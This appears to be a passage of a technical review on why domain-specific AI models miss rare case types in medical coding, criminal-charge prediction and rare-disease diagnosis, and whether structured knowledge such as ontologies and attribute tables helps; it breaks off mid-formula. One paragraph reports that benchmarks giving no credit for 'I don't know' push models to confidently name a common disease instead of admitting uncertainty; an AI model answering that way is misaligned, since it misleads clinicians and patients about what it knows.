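# Rare and unseen case types in domain-specific AI models, and whether structured knowledge helps

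## What rare case types and structured priors are

Hospitals, courts and clinics sort cases into categories, and researchers have built models that learn from past records to do part of the sorting. In those records, a few categories account for most of the cases. For example, the notes in MIMIC-IV, a public database of patient records from a single medical centre, carry 26,096 different codes for diagnoses and procedures. Over 70% of those codes occur fewer than 10 times, according to Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Probability-Biased Attention over Directed Bipartite Graphs for Long-Tail ICD Coding*.

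In *CoLa-ICD*, Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman (2026) found that 480 ICD codes each appear on more than 500 training notes, while 19,532 appear on only one to ten. The training set has about 110,000 notes with about 16 codes each, so those 19,532 codes, three quarters of the total, can supply at most about 11% of the labelled examples. The real share must be lower, because Nguyen, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), who built the benchmark, report in *Mimic-IV-ICD* that half of all the codes occur on three notes or fewer.

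A case type is a category to which someone must assign a case, such as a billing code, a criminal charge or a diagnosis. The few frequent types are the head of the distribution, and the many types with few examples each form its long tail. Developers train a domain-specific model for decisions in a single field. Some train it from scratch on only the field's own records. Others start with a language model already trained on a large amount of text (pretraining) and train it further on labelled cases (fine-tuning). Chen and colleagues, for instance, began with GatorTron, a language model pretrained on medical text.

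### Three tasks

Medical coding assigns standard codes to clinicians' notes about a patient. The codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization maintains. Trained coders usually do the work, and hospitals use the codes for reimbursement, planning and research, as *Artificial intelligence for automated ICD-10 coding* describes. An automatic coder reads a discharge summary, about 1,660 words long on average in MIMIC-IV, and returns the codes that apply. The summary's wording often differs from the catalogue's. For example, a note that mentions "viral gastroenteritis" should get the code for viral intestinal infection.

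Even MIMIC-IV has no examples of roughly five in six codes in the American edition of ICD-10. For fiscal 2027, that edition has 79,258 procedure codes, according to CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, and 74,879 billable diagnosis codes, according to the vendor HCC Buddy's *FY2027 ICD-10-CM* (2026).

Charge prediction is the task of identifying the offence from a statement of facts. Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *CAIL2018*, collected 2,676,075 Chinese criminal cases with 202 different charges. The ten most common charges cover 79.0% of the cases and the ten rarest cover 0.12%. Hu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Few-Shot Charge Prediction with Discriminative Legal Attributes*, found a similar skew in their own dataset. Its top ten charges cover 78.1% of cases and its bottom fifty, which include scalping relics, cover less than 0.5%. Both datasets exclude the rarest charges.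 Xiao and colleagues dropped charges with fewer than 30 cases, such as insulting the national flag and jailbreak, and Hu and colleagues kept only charges with at least ten. Overall accuracy can hide poor performance on rare charges. One simple neural network reached 97.6% accuracy on the CAIL2018 charges, but the share of each charge's cases that it identified averaged 21.4%.

The third task is to rank possible diagnoses for a patient who may have a rare disease. The model receives the patient's symptoms, signs and test findings and returns a list of diseases, with the most likely first. Two reference works supply most of the vocabulary.

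Orphanet is the catalogue of rare diseases, and a team at the French research institute INSERM produces its nomenclature. Each entry has a permanent number (its ORPHAcode), a preferred name, synonyms and a short definition. *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases* (Lucano, 2026) reports that the July 2025 release lists 6,527 rare disorders, where "rare" means affecting at most 1 person in 2,000. About 85% of rare diseases affect fewer than one person in a million. MIMIC-IV covers 180,733 patients, so if they were a random sample of the population, the expected number with a given disease this rare would be below 0.2. Hospital patients are not a random sample, so this figure is only a rough guide. Only 415 of the 6,527 disorders (6.4%) have an ICD-10 code with exactly the same meaning, so billing records cannot single out most rare diseases even when the coder makes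 no mistake.

The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) covers the findings. An ontology is a curated vocabulary whose terms form a hierarchy. In HPO, "is-a" links connect each abnormality to the broader ones it is a kind of. The HPO team has also annotated diseases with the terms that describe them. The April 2023 version had over 13,000 terms and over 156,000 annotations, according to *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases*. Ontobee's *Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO)* page lists 32,772 classes for the September 2026 release, but that figure includes terms imported from other ontologies, so it can't be used to measure HPO's growth.

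### Why an error in the tail can cost more

A model's errors on rare diseases are a particular concern because doctors often lack the experience to correct them. Errors on common diseases can also be deadly and affect more people, but doctors can usually correct them from experience. *Repercussions of Diagnostic Delay in Rare Diseases*, a review, lists lack of experience as the primary cause of delay in a study of 324 patients in Galicia, Spain. Those patients waited 4.8 years on average for the right diagnosis, and about a third waited five years or more. The patients with the longest delays were less independent in daily life, though they were also older at diagnosis, which could account for part of the difference. Age is a less plausible explanation for the loss of genetic counselling, because a family cannot plan around a hereditary disease that has not been diagnosed.

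Delays in diagnosing rare diseases vary a lot between countries and samples. *ZebraMap* puts the average at about 4.7 years for Europe and cites a Chinese finding that nearly 73% of adult patients were first misdiagnosed. In a Romanian survey, *Diagnostic pathways and unmet healthcare needs in rare diseases*, nearly half of respondents reported a diagnosis within six months of the first consultation, and about a third reported waiting a year or more. These figures show how long a missed diagnosis can go uncorrected, but they don't measure how often a model would cause one.

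Replacing a rare billing code with a similar, more common one mostly costs money and misdirects resources, as Nguyen and colleagues note. It also tends to remove clinical detail that only the rare code carries from the record. In criminal law, theft and robbery can share nearly all their facts, but the difference matters a great deal to the defendant.

### Head, tail and unseen types

Studies usually call a case type rare when it has about ten or fewer training examples, and "rare type" has that meaning here unless otherwise noted. Chen and colleagues set the line at fewer than 10 training cases for two of their datasets and fewer than 100 for the third. *SECaps* (2018), a study of charge prediction, defined low-frequency charges as those with 10 cases or fewer and high-frequency charges as those with more than 100. *ShifaMind* (2026), by contrast, used only the 50 most common ICD-10 codes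 in MIMIC-IV and split them into head, middle and tail. Its rarest tail code, for a raised white-cell count, still has 9,435 admissions, so a gain on that tail is not evidence of a gain on a code with four notes.

An unseen type is a case type with no labelled example in the data used for training or fine-tuning. In MIMIC-IV, 866 of the 26,096 ICD-10 codes are absent from the training notes. Nguyen and colleagues report that 6.3% of codes occur only in the test notes. This fits their other counts only if it is a share of the 9,159 codes in the test set, which makes it a little under 600 codes. A language model may still have read the definition of an unseen disease, or a textbook chapter on it, during pretraining, and current models probably have.

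A rare type is also different from a rare disease. A specialist clinic may see one rare disease every week, which makes it a common type in that clinic's data. An everyday injury can fall under a rare type because the catalogue divides cases so finely. ICD-9, the older edition, has a code for a railway collision that injures a pedal cyclist.

### What counts as a structured prior

A model trained only on cases can learn a template, a recurring form of wording or fact pattern that goes with a label, without using the features that define the label. *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?* (2022) concluded that charge prediction models tend to do this. A structured prior is explicit knowledge, in any of several forms, that developers give the model in addition to labelled cases.

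The simplest structured prior is a hierarchy. In ICD-10, code Z00.01 (a general adult examination with abnormal findings) belongs under Z00 (general examinations). The training notes in MIMIC-IV contain 25,230 codes but only 2,220 parent categories, or about eleven codes per parent, so a code with two examples usually shares a parent with codes that have more.

Hu and colleagues built an attribute table for 149 criminal charges. Three master's students in criminal law chose ten yes-or-no features, such as violence, death and profit purpose, that separate easily confused charges, and filled in the values for each charge. Manslaughter is marked "No" for intentional crime, "Yes" for death, and "not available" for involvement of a state organ, since the charge does not depend on it. The work took less than ten hours.

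The same study required the facts of a case to be consistent with the attributes the table lists for its charge. If an attribute is marked Yes, the facts must show that feature, and if it is marked No, they must not. An attribute marked "not available" places no constraint on the facts. For example, if a defendant breaks into a dormitory, steals two phones, a wallet and a tablet, and then attacks the victim who catches him, the violence makes the crime robbery, even though almost all the facts resemble theft.

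A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities. Orphanet's definition of atypical haemolytic uraemic syndrome, a kidney and blood disorder, would become three links, connecting the disease to haemolytic anaemia, a low platelet count and acute kidney dysfunction. In law, *From Graph to Word Bag* (2024) linked charges such as snatch and robbery to their constituent elements, the behaviours that the law punishes under each charge. *Application of knowledge graphs in rare disease research* (Fei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes how large graphs are built. The builders choose the kinds of entity and link, extract facts from databases and papers, merge duplicates and resolve conflicts, and check the result for gaps and errors.

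Some of what the literature calls a graph is a different kind of object. Chen and colleagues connect codes that appear together on the same notes, for example urea cycle disorder, a rare metabolic disease, with acidosis, which it often triggers. The strength of a link is a conditional probability,

$$P(\text{common} \mid \text{rare}) = \frac{N(\text{rare and common together})}{N(\text{rare})},$$

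and both counts come from the training notes. If a rare code has three notes, the probability can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and a single different patient moves it by a third. For an unseen code the denominator is zero. Such a graph may help a model use its data better, but it brings in no knowledge from outside the data, and strictly speaking it is not a prior at all.

Curated knowledge can differ widely between sources. *A custom phenotypic profile for Fanconi anemia* (Connelly, Laraway and colleagues, 2026) compares the HPO terms that two standard sources attach to Fanconi anaemia, a rare disorder of DNA repair. OMIM, a catalogue of genetic disorders, had 215 terms and Orphanet had 106, but only 36 appeared in both. The team then worked through the clinical care guidelines and produced a profile of 264 terms, 161 of which were in neither source. A model's attribute table for the disease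 therefore depends heavily on which source it comes from.

### Where structure can enter a system

Structured knowledge can be built into how a model represents its labels. Many coding models keep a vector, a list of numbers, for each code. They use it as a query to find the words in a note that are relevant to the code, then use those words to estimate the probability that the code applies. When a code has only two training notes, the notes alone are hardly enough to learn a good vector. Cheng and colleagues therefore build the vector from the code's official description, synonyms from a medical thesaurus and phrases written by a language model, and then let codes that occur together share information.

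Structured knowledge can also enter through the input. A diagnosis system can receive a list of the patient's Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) terms instead of raw text. Because the terms are linked, software can recognise that two differently worded findings are closely related. *AI-Guided Systems Neurogenomics in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* notes that a precise HPO profile improves the ranking of candidate gene variants, while a coarse or incomplete one weakens it. Software that extracts the terms from notes must also handle negation, or it will record symptoms the doctor ruled out as present.

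A third route is to consult a source at decision time. In this approach, usually called retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches an external collection and gives the results to a language model along with the case. One of the rare-disease systems that Fei and colleagues list finds similar cases for the prompt by walking at random through a graph merged from HPO, Orphanet and two other catalogues. Some legal systems do something similar with precedents. In PLJP, which *LegalEvolver* (2026) uses as a comparison, smaller legal models propose candidate labels, and the system retrieves past cases for a language model to use. Because precedents are ordinary text, an improvement from retrieving them doesn't show that structured knowledge helps.

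The last route is the training signal. Hu and colleagues trained their model to predict the ten attributes as well as the charge, and added up the two errors:

$$L = L_{\text{charge}} + \alpha \, L_{\text{attr}}$$

Here α sets the weight of the attribute part, and attributes marked "not available" contribute nothing. Every charge shares the same ten attributes, so what the model learns about violence from thousands of common cases can carry over to a charge with only a dozen cases. Structured knowledge can also be used to generate training cases. In *Synthetic Clinical Notes for Rare ICD Codes*, Vo, Wu and Ding (2025) used code taxonomy, synonyms and co-occurrence patterns to generate 90,000 artificial discharge summaries covering 7,902 codes. Graph-based supervision means using a graph to supply training questions, simulated cases or rewards.

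The routes can be combined. *From Graph to Word Bag* uses its graph to choose keywords for each charge, then penalises the model during training when its attention shifts away from them. The graph therefore affects the model only through the training signal.

### The question for the evidence

Comparing a model with added knowledge to the same model without it cannot show whether structure improves performance on rare types more than extra data, a larger model or plain text would. Adding the knowledge usually changes something else as well.

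The knowledge that Cheng and colleagues add is mostly synonyms and phrases. Removing this text lowered the score on the rarest codes about twice as much as removing the graph of co-occurring codes. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote many of the phrases, just as GPT-4o wrote the code descriptions for Chen and colleagues, so some of the gain may come from medical knowledge passed from a large general model to a small one. Vo and colleagues' synthetic notes brought a modest improvement, but they both increased the number of notes and were built on structure. Only a comparison with an equal number of notes generated without the structure could separate the two effects.

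The most direct way to test whether a graph's facts help is to scramble its links and rerun the method. If the score on rare types does not drop, the facts did not cause the gain.

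## Theory of why models trained on skewed data miss rare types

A model can miss a rare case type for two reasons. One is a skewed prior: the model has learned what sets the rare type apart, but the common type was so frequent in training that it still scores higher. The other is missing knowledge: nothing in the training data describes the rare type well enough for the model to recognise it. ("Prior" here has its statistical sense, the probability of a type before anyone looks at the facts of the case. Structured priors are something else.)

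If all types were equally common, a model whose only fault was a skewed prior would get the rare cases right, but a model that lacked knowledge of the rare types would still get them wrong.

### A skewed prior

Developers usually train a classifier to minimise its average loss over the training cases. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. With $N$ cases, of which $n_k$ belong to type $k$, the average splits up by type:

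$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{cases}} \text{loss} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\bar{L}_k$$

Here $\bar{L}_k$ is the mean loss on type $k$, so each type is weighted by its frequency. The ten rarest charges in the CAIL2018 collection of criminal cases therefore hardly affect the average loss.

Suppose a case could fall under either of two charges, and the training data have 99 cases of the common charge for every case of the rare one. The facts favour the rare charge 20 to 1, meaning that such facts are 20 times as likely in a case of the rare charge as in a case of the common one. Bayes' rule multiplies the two ratios:

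$$\frac{P(\text{rare}\mid\text{facts})}{P(\text{common}\mid\text{facts})} = 20 \times \frac{1}{99} \approx 0.2$$

A model that has learned both ratios perfectly gives the rare charge a probability of about 17%, so it picks the common charge every time these facts come up. It would pick the rare charge only if the facts favoured that charge by more than 99 to 1.

Whether this counts as a mistake depends on the goal. Of every 119 cases with these facts, 99 belong to the common charge and 20 to the rare one. If future cases have the same proportions, always picking the common charge is right 83% of the time, the highest possible accuracy, but it gives all 20 defendants in the rare cases the wrong charge.

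Medical coding is a more extreme case, because a coding model typically decides on each code separately, and the alternative to a rare code is "does not apply". In MIMIC-IV, a code that appears on two of the roughly 110,000 training notes has prior odds of about 1 to 55,000. If a note contains wording that is 10,000 times as likely when the code applies as when it doesn't, the odds that the code applies are still below 1 to 5.

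Logit adjustment takes the training frequency back out of the score. A classifier's raw scores, or logits, behave like logarithms of probabilities, so dividing by the frequency becomes a subtraction:

$$z'_y = z_y - \log P_{\text{train}}(y)$$

In the example, the common charge leads by about 1.6 before the adjustment. The subtraction raises the rare charge by 4.6 relative to the common one, which puts it ahead by 3.0, the logarithm of 20. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) explains that the adjusted score is the right one for minimising the balanced error rate, which averages the error over types instead of over cases.

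Reweighting does the same thing during training. If developers multiply the loss on every case of the rare charge by 99, the two charges carry equal weight and the model should learn odds of 20 to 1. Oversampling, which repeats the rare cases, has a similar effect.

None of these methods gives the model new information. If the model can't tell the two charges apart, correction changes its odds from 1:99 to 1:1, which is a coin toss. Likewise, 99 copies of one case contain no more facts than one copy.

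Image experiments show both the gain and the limit. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) used CIFAR100-LT, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The largest class has 100 times as many training images as the smallest. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Correction | Frequent classes | Middle classes | Rare classes | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced sampling | 64.3 | 49.7 | 18.2 | 45.8 |
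| Logit adjustment | 62.4 | 48.8 | 26.1 | 47.2 |
| Both | 48.7 | 51.0 | 31.4 | 45.0 |

With both corrections, the model did worse on the frequent classes than on the middle ones, so the corrections probably went too far. It still got fewer than a third of the rare images right. Most of the remaining errors on rare images seem to come from missing knowledge, since shifting the prior further toward rare classes would only reduce accuracy on the other classes.

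Logit adjustment assumes that a model's prior equals the label frequencies in its training set. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) shows that the two can differ and estimates the prior from the model's average predictions instead. Using this estimate improved twelve published image classifiers by 0.2 to 1.7 points. The assumption is probably even less accurate for a fine-tuned language model, which already has a prior from pretraining, because how often people write about a disease is a poor guide to how often a clinic sees it.

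A second assumption is that a type's training cases look like its future cases. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that this fails for rare types, because a few examples cannot show how varied future cases will be. The method also needs a score for each type. A language model that answers in text doesn't produce these scores, so developers have to compute one for the wording of every possible label.

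Language models have the same skew at the level of words. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explains that a model can often lower its loss by predicting a generic continuation instead of the rare true one. Common settings for generating text then discard the least likely words before choosing one, and the correct word may be among those discarded.

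A strong prior can even override information in the prompt. A model told that London is the capital of Poland may still answer Warsaw when asked for the capital. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found across 31 models that models tend to favour the memorised answer more when they are larger or the subject is more frequent, though model families varied a lot and rephrasing the question could change the result. Warsaw is the correct answer, but in a clinic the same tendency could lead a model to overlook the finding that makes a case unusual.

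### Missing knowledge and single examples

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a model trained on long-tailed data has to memorise single examples to come close to the best possible accuracy. He uses this to explain why the best image classifiers fit nearly every training example, including odd and mislabelled ones, even though textbook theory treats this as overfitting.

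In Feldman's definition, a model has memorised the label of an example if it predicts the label after training with the example but not after training without it:

$$\text{mem}(i) = P(\text{right on } i \mid \text{trained with } i) - P(\text{right on } i \mid \text{trained without } i)$$

The argument treats the data as a mixture of many small groups, such as one species of bird photographed from one angle. A training set of $n$ examples will contain many groups with exactly one example. Some of these groups make up about one case in $n$, so another member is likely to turn up later, and memorising the example pays off. Others are so rare that it never will. From one example, nobody can tell which kind of group it came from. A learner that declines to fit such examples therefore loses accuracy on the groups that will return, and the only way to avoid the loss is to fit them all. Feldman turns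 this into a bound:

$$\text{error} \ge \text{best possible error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{expected number of single examples not fitted})$$

The factor $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a group, given that it appeared exactly once. Feldman considers 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, where the $i$-th most common group has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their groups, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. With ten equally common labels, even the best learner has an error of about 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit the single examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

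Limiting memorisation therefore reduces accuracy most on rare types. Differential privacy is a training method that limits how much any single record can influence the model, which makes it attractive for patient data. Feldman cites experiments in which it lowered accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%, and argues that accuracy falls more for small subgroups. A hospital that trained its coding model this way would probably lose the most accuracy on codes with only one or two notes. In later experiments, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang removed memorised examples from image datasets, and accuracy on new images fell significantly.

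The bound may not carry over well to fine-tuned language models, because it applies only if the learner can't infer the label from the rest of the data. That condition fits a coding model trained from scratch on hospital notes. But a language model's pretraining data may have included a description of the disease, so the single case isn't its only source of information.

Feldman also assumes that what a model learns from one example carries over to other members of the group. This is doubtful for discharge summaries, which are long and carry many codes, with perhaps one phrase supporting the rare code. The model can fit the note by linking that code to the patient's other illnesses, which won't help with the next patient who has it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far such settings generalise to more typical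 datasets. By contrast, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that models can combine memorised rare examples to handle new cases.

### Facts seen only once

Alan Turing found that the chance that the next case belongs to a type missing from the records is roughly the share of recorded cases whose type appears exactly once. If 3% of a clinic's cases are the only ones with their diagnosis, about 3% of the next cases should have a diagnosis that is new to the clinic.

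Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to put a lower bound on the errors of base models, which are language models that have been pretrained but not trained further. They consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the pretraining data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

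The proof compares generating an answer with a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can serve as a judge: it accepts a statement if it gives the statement a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate when generating is at least about twice its error rate as a judge. For the birthday of a person whom the training data never mention, the judge can only guess, because 364 wrong dates look exactly like the right one. For facts without a pattern, the bound is

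$$\text{error} \ge s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $s$ is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, $E$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and $N$ is the number of training examples. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies. Pretraining keeps it small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would lower the loss.

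The third term is about 0.32 when there are as many examples as MIMIC-IV, a medical dataset, has training notes. The bound then gives no information unless nearly a third of the examples are one-offs, so it is useful for pretraining on web text but of little use for a fine-tuning set of this size.

Fine-tuned models can also escape the bound another way, because further training can move them away from calibration and teach them to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues stress that only base models have to make these errors. They add that the usual tests discourage models from saying "I don't know", since nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for it. A model tuned to such tests will name a common disease when it should admit that it can't identify the rare one.

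Facts in medicine and law vary in how arbitrary they are. The number that Orphanet gives a disease is almost as arbitrary as a birthday, but a statute sets out the elements of a criminal offence, and they recur across offences. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper in this line of work, found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on systematic facts, or on facts that tend to appear more than once. The theory therefore predicts more errors on isolated details, such as code numbers, than on rules.

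### How much language models recall about rare subjects

The first evidence on real models came from trivia questions. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and over 55% when there were 10,000.

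People given the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that rare questions aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that previously had many documents, which is good evidence that the documents caused the earlier success. The researchers extrapolate that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on the rare questions.

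Models have improved much since then, but they still do worse on rare subjects. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the answers against bibliographic databases. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million published works. It scored 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 published works.

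Smith and colleagues fitted a curve to 16 of the models. In this fit, a tenfold increase in parameters raises the score as much as a roughly 1,600-fold increase in the literature on a topic. The fit explains 60% of the variation. The number of published works is only a stand-in for training data, which nobody outside the companies can inspect. The study did not vary frequency independently of other factors, so it is weaker evidence of cause than Kandpal and colleagues' retraining experiment.

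The failures of the smallest models show how the two causes combine. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were the same 1971 book listed with different years. When a model lacks the knowledge it needs, it produces something frequent instead. A coding model that assigns a common code in place of a rare one may be doing the same.

A large language model can also miss a fact either because it never stored it or because it stored it but can't recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first gave each model the original passage, cut off just before the fact, and counted the fact as stored if the model could supply it. Then they asked the model ordinary questions about the fact.

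GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the tested facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of those from the most-read Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-read. When it had to answer without reasoning first, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-read pages and 63.3% from the least-read. Reasoning before answering narrowed this gap from about 21 points to 12.5. So a strong model may have stored a rare disease's features and still fail to produce them when a case requires them. The test may overstate the models' abilities, though, because every fact in it has a Wikipedia page, and facts known only from a few case reports could be much harder.

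*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) used models whose training data are public and found that accuracy rises with how often the subject appears in that data and, less strongly, with how often the written form of its name appears. A note that uses an old synonym for a rare disease may therefore be harder for a model than one that uses the standard name.

A fine-tuned model learns from both pretraining text and labelled cases, and a case type can be common in one and rare in the other. A disease with no labelled cases may have thousands of articles about it, while a billing code with 50 labelled notes may have almost no text beyond its official description. The medical coding experiments covered later measure how accuracy depends on the number of labelled notes.

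### When skew merges the rare types

Skew can also keep a model from learning what it could have learned from its training data. Fang, He and colleagues (2021) showed in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* how this happens in the last layer of a classifier. This layer has one weight vector for each type. It multiplies each vector by the network's summary of the case and picks the type with the highest product.

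When all types have equally many examples, a fully trained network spreads these vectors as far apart as possible. When the numbers are uneven, the vectors of the rare types move closer together. Above a certain ratio between frequent and rare types, they become identical. The network then gives all the rare types the same probability, whatever the case looks like. Fang and colleagues call this minority collapse.

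This again happens because training minimizes the average loss. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, limits the total length of the vectors. Under that limit, separating the frequent types from each other reduces the average loss much more than separating the rare ones.

Fang and colleagues derived the effect from a simplified model that treats the network's summaries as free variables, then confirmed it in real image networks. In one comparison, each rare class had five or six training images, and each frequent class had either the same number or 1,000 times as many. Accuracy on the rare classes was worse when the frequent classes had more images, in some runs below 10%, even though the number of rare images was the same.

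Oversampling helped some networks much more than others. On pictures of clothing, it raised one network's accuracy on the rare classes from 15.3% to 41.1%, but another's only from 5.5% to 8.1%. Repeating the rare images 1,000 times, which balances the counts completely, never gave the best result. Logit adjustment after training can't separate equally rare types whose scores have collapsed to the same value, because it raises those scores by the same amount.

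How far this applies depends on the model. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model* (Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2024) derived the exact number of examples below which a type collapses in networks trained to the end with weight decay. Weaker decay raises the imbalance ratio at which types collapse, and *Imbalance Trouble* (2022) found no collapse when decay is weak enough. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proved a similar result for contrastive training, which pulls similar examples together and pushes others apart. In that setting, collapse is certain once one type makes up about 93% of the data and the rest are equally rare. No charge in CAIL2018 comes near that share.

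Developers usually fine-tune language models for only a few passes over the data, far from the end state that these theorems describe. A model that writes out its label has no separate vector for each type, so the theory doesn't cover it directly. Many medical coding models do keep a vector for each code, and their data are skewed enough, but they make a yes-or-no decision on each code, while the theorems concern a choice of one type among many. A milder effect is more plausible for these models, in which the rare types' vectors crowd together and the types become easy to confuse with each other. Fang and colleagues found this crowding even when the skew was below the threshold.

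### How a template becomes a shortcut

Cases of a frequent type often share wording, and a model may give their label to cases of a rare type described in the same words. For example, 1,000 case reports might all describe someone entering a dormitory and taking phones. The charge is theft in 990 of them and robbery in the other ten, where the thief also attacked someone. A model that links this wording to theft and ignores everything else is right 99% of the time.

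The model could do better by learning that violence turns theft into robbery, but this would reduce its training loss only slightly. If it always predicts theft with 99% probability, its average cross-entropy loss on these reports is about 0.056, so learning about violence could reduce the loss by at most that much. If half the reports were robberies, the possible reduction would be 0.69, about twelve times as much. The ten robberies may also describe violence in different words, such as a punch in one and a knife in another, so each description might appear only once.

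Here the template gives the model a skewed prior, and the model also never learns the feature that defines the rare charge, which is violence. Logit adjustment after training can't fix this. A model that doesn't use violence as a feature gives all 1,000 reports the same scores, so a shift large enough to change one prediction to robbery changes them all. Reweighting during training has a better chance because it makes the ten robberies count for more, but it still depends on those ten cases showing violence in a form that the model can recognise in other reports.

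Fine-tuned language models have an advantage because their pretraining data describes violence in many ways. This variety seems to matter. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reports that, in experiments on synthetic data, models fine-tuned on question templates could recall a fact only if it had appeared in several templates during pretraining. But fine-tuning on skewed cases still rewards relying on template wording, and a model can have the concept of violence but not use it to choose the charge. Tests on legal models, covered later, measure how much they rely on wording. This reliance is especially likely to cause errors on a rare type whose few cases all come from one court or clinic, because the model may learn that institution's phrasing as a sign of the type.

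## Theory of what a structured prior can add

A system can recognise a case type it has never seen if it learns to detect general features from common types and then looks up which features define the new type. Hu and colleagues' attribute table for criminal charges could work this way. Once a model has learned to detect the ten attributes in cases of common charges, a lawyer could add a row for a new charge, and the model could assign cases to that charge without having seen any examples of it.

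### Recognising a type from its attributes

Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues (2009), in *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, gave this idea a formal version. Their classifier chains two functions:

$$H(x) = L(S(x))$$

$S$ turns the input $x$ into a list of attributes, and $L$ returns the type whose row in a table is closest to that list. In their example, the attributes of an animal are whether it is furry, has a tail, breathes underwater, eats meat and moves slowly, so the row for a dog is 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. If $S$ detects fur and a tail in a photograph, $L$ has a good chance of returning "dog", even if the training photographs included no dogs.

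This works only if the system can learn the attributes from types that do have cases and the table has the right row for the unseen type. If no charge in the training data involves a state organ, for example, the model can't learn to detect that attribute, so a correct row that mentions it is of little use.

Choosing the closest row in the table can correct some mistakes in detecting attributes, if the rows differ enough. Suppose the table describes each charge by ten yes-or-no attributes, and each detector is right 95% of the time, independently of the others. If every combination of attributes belonged to some charge, a single mistake would give the wrong charge, and the system would be right only 60% of the time. If any two charges differed in at least three attributes, the closest row would still be the right one after one mistake, and the system would be right at least 91% of the time.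 Charges that are easy to confuse, such as theft and robbery, probably differ in few attributes, so even one or two mistakes could give the wrong charge.

Palatucci and colleagues tested the method on brain scans. Nine people looked at 60 words, such as "bear" and "truck", while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The table held online workers' answers to 218 questions about each word, such as whether the object is man-made. After training on 58 words, the system told the other two apart 80.9% of the time, against 50% by chance. With a table built from how often words occur together in text, it scored 69.7%.

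The system did much worse when the candidates included the words it had trained on. It ranked the unseen word first among all 60 words in 12 of 540 attempts, and chance would give nine. Palatucci and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards the attributes of the training words. To diagnose an unseen disease, a model likewise has to score it above every disease in the training records.

Their proof that the method can work assumes that every member of a type has the same attributes, but few findings occur in every patient with a given disease. Mazzetto, Menghini and colleagues (2022), in *Tight Lower Bounds on Worst-Case Guarantees for Zero-Shot Learning with Attributes*, instead use a table of how often each attribute occurs in each type. They show that some types can still be indistinguishable even when the attribute detectors are perfect.

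Their example has two types and two attributes, and each attribute occurs in half the cases of each type. Cases of one type might always have both attributes or neither, while cases of the other have exactly one. Counting attributes then identifies every case. But cases of both types might instead always have both attributes or neither, and then no method does better than a coin toss. The table of how often each attribute occurs in each type is the same in both situations, so no method that relies only on this table can guarantee an error below 50%. The researchers compute this lower limit for any table, and on image datasets it helped predict which types standard methods would confuse.

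The floor doesn't include errors from detectors that fail on new types. Mazzetto and colleagues point out that these errors can be arbitrarily large, and nobody can measure them without labelled cases of the unseen types.

### Multiplying the evidence

With a table of frequencies, a system can apply Bayes' rule instead of searching for the closest row. LIRICAL, a tool that ranks possible diagnoses for patients with a suspected genetic disease, works this way. Robinson, Ravanmehr and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Clinical Genomics with a Likelihood Ratio Paradigm*, describe the method. The likelihood ratio of a finding is its probability in patients with the disease divided by its probability in patients without it. The odds of disease $D$ after findings $h_1, \dots, h_n$ are the prior odds times the product of the ratios:

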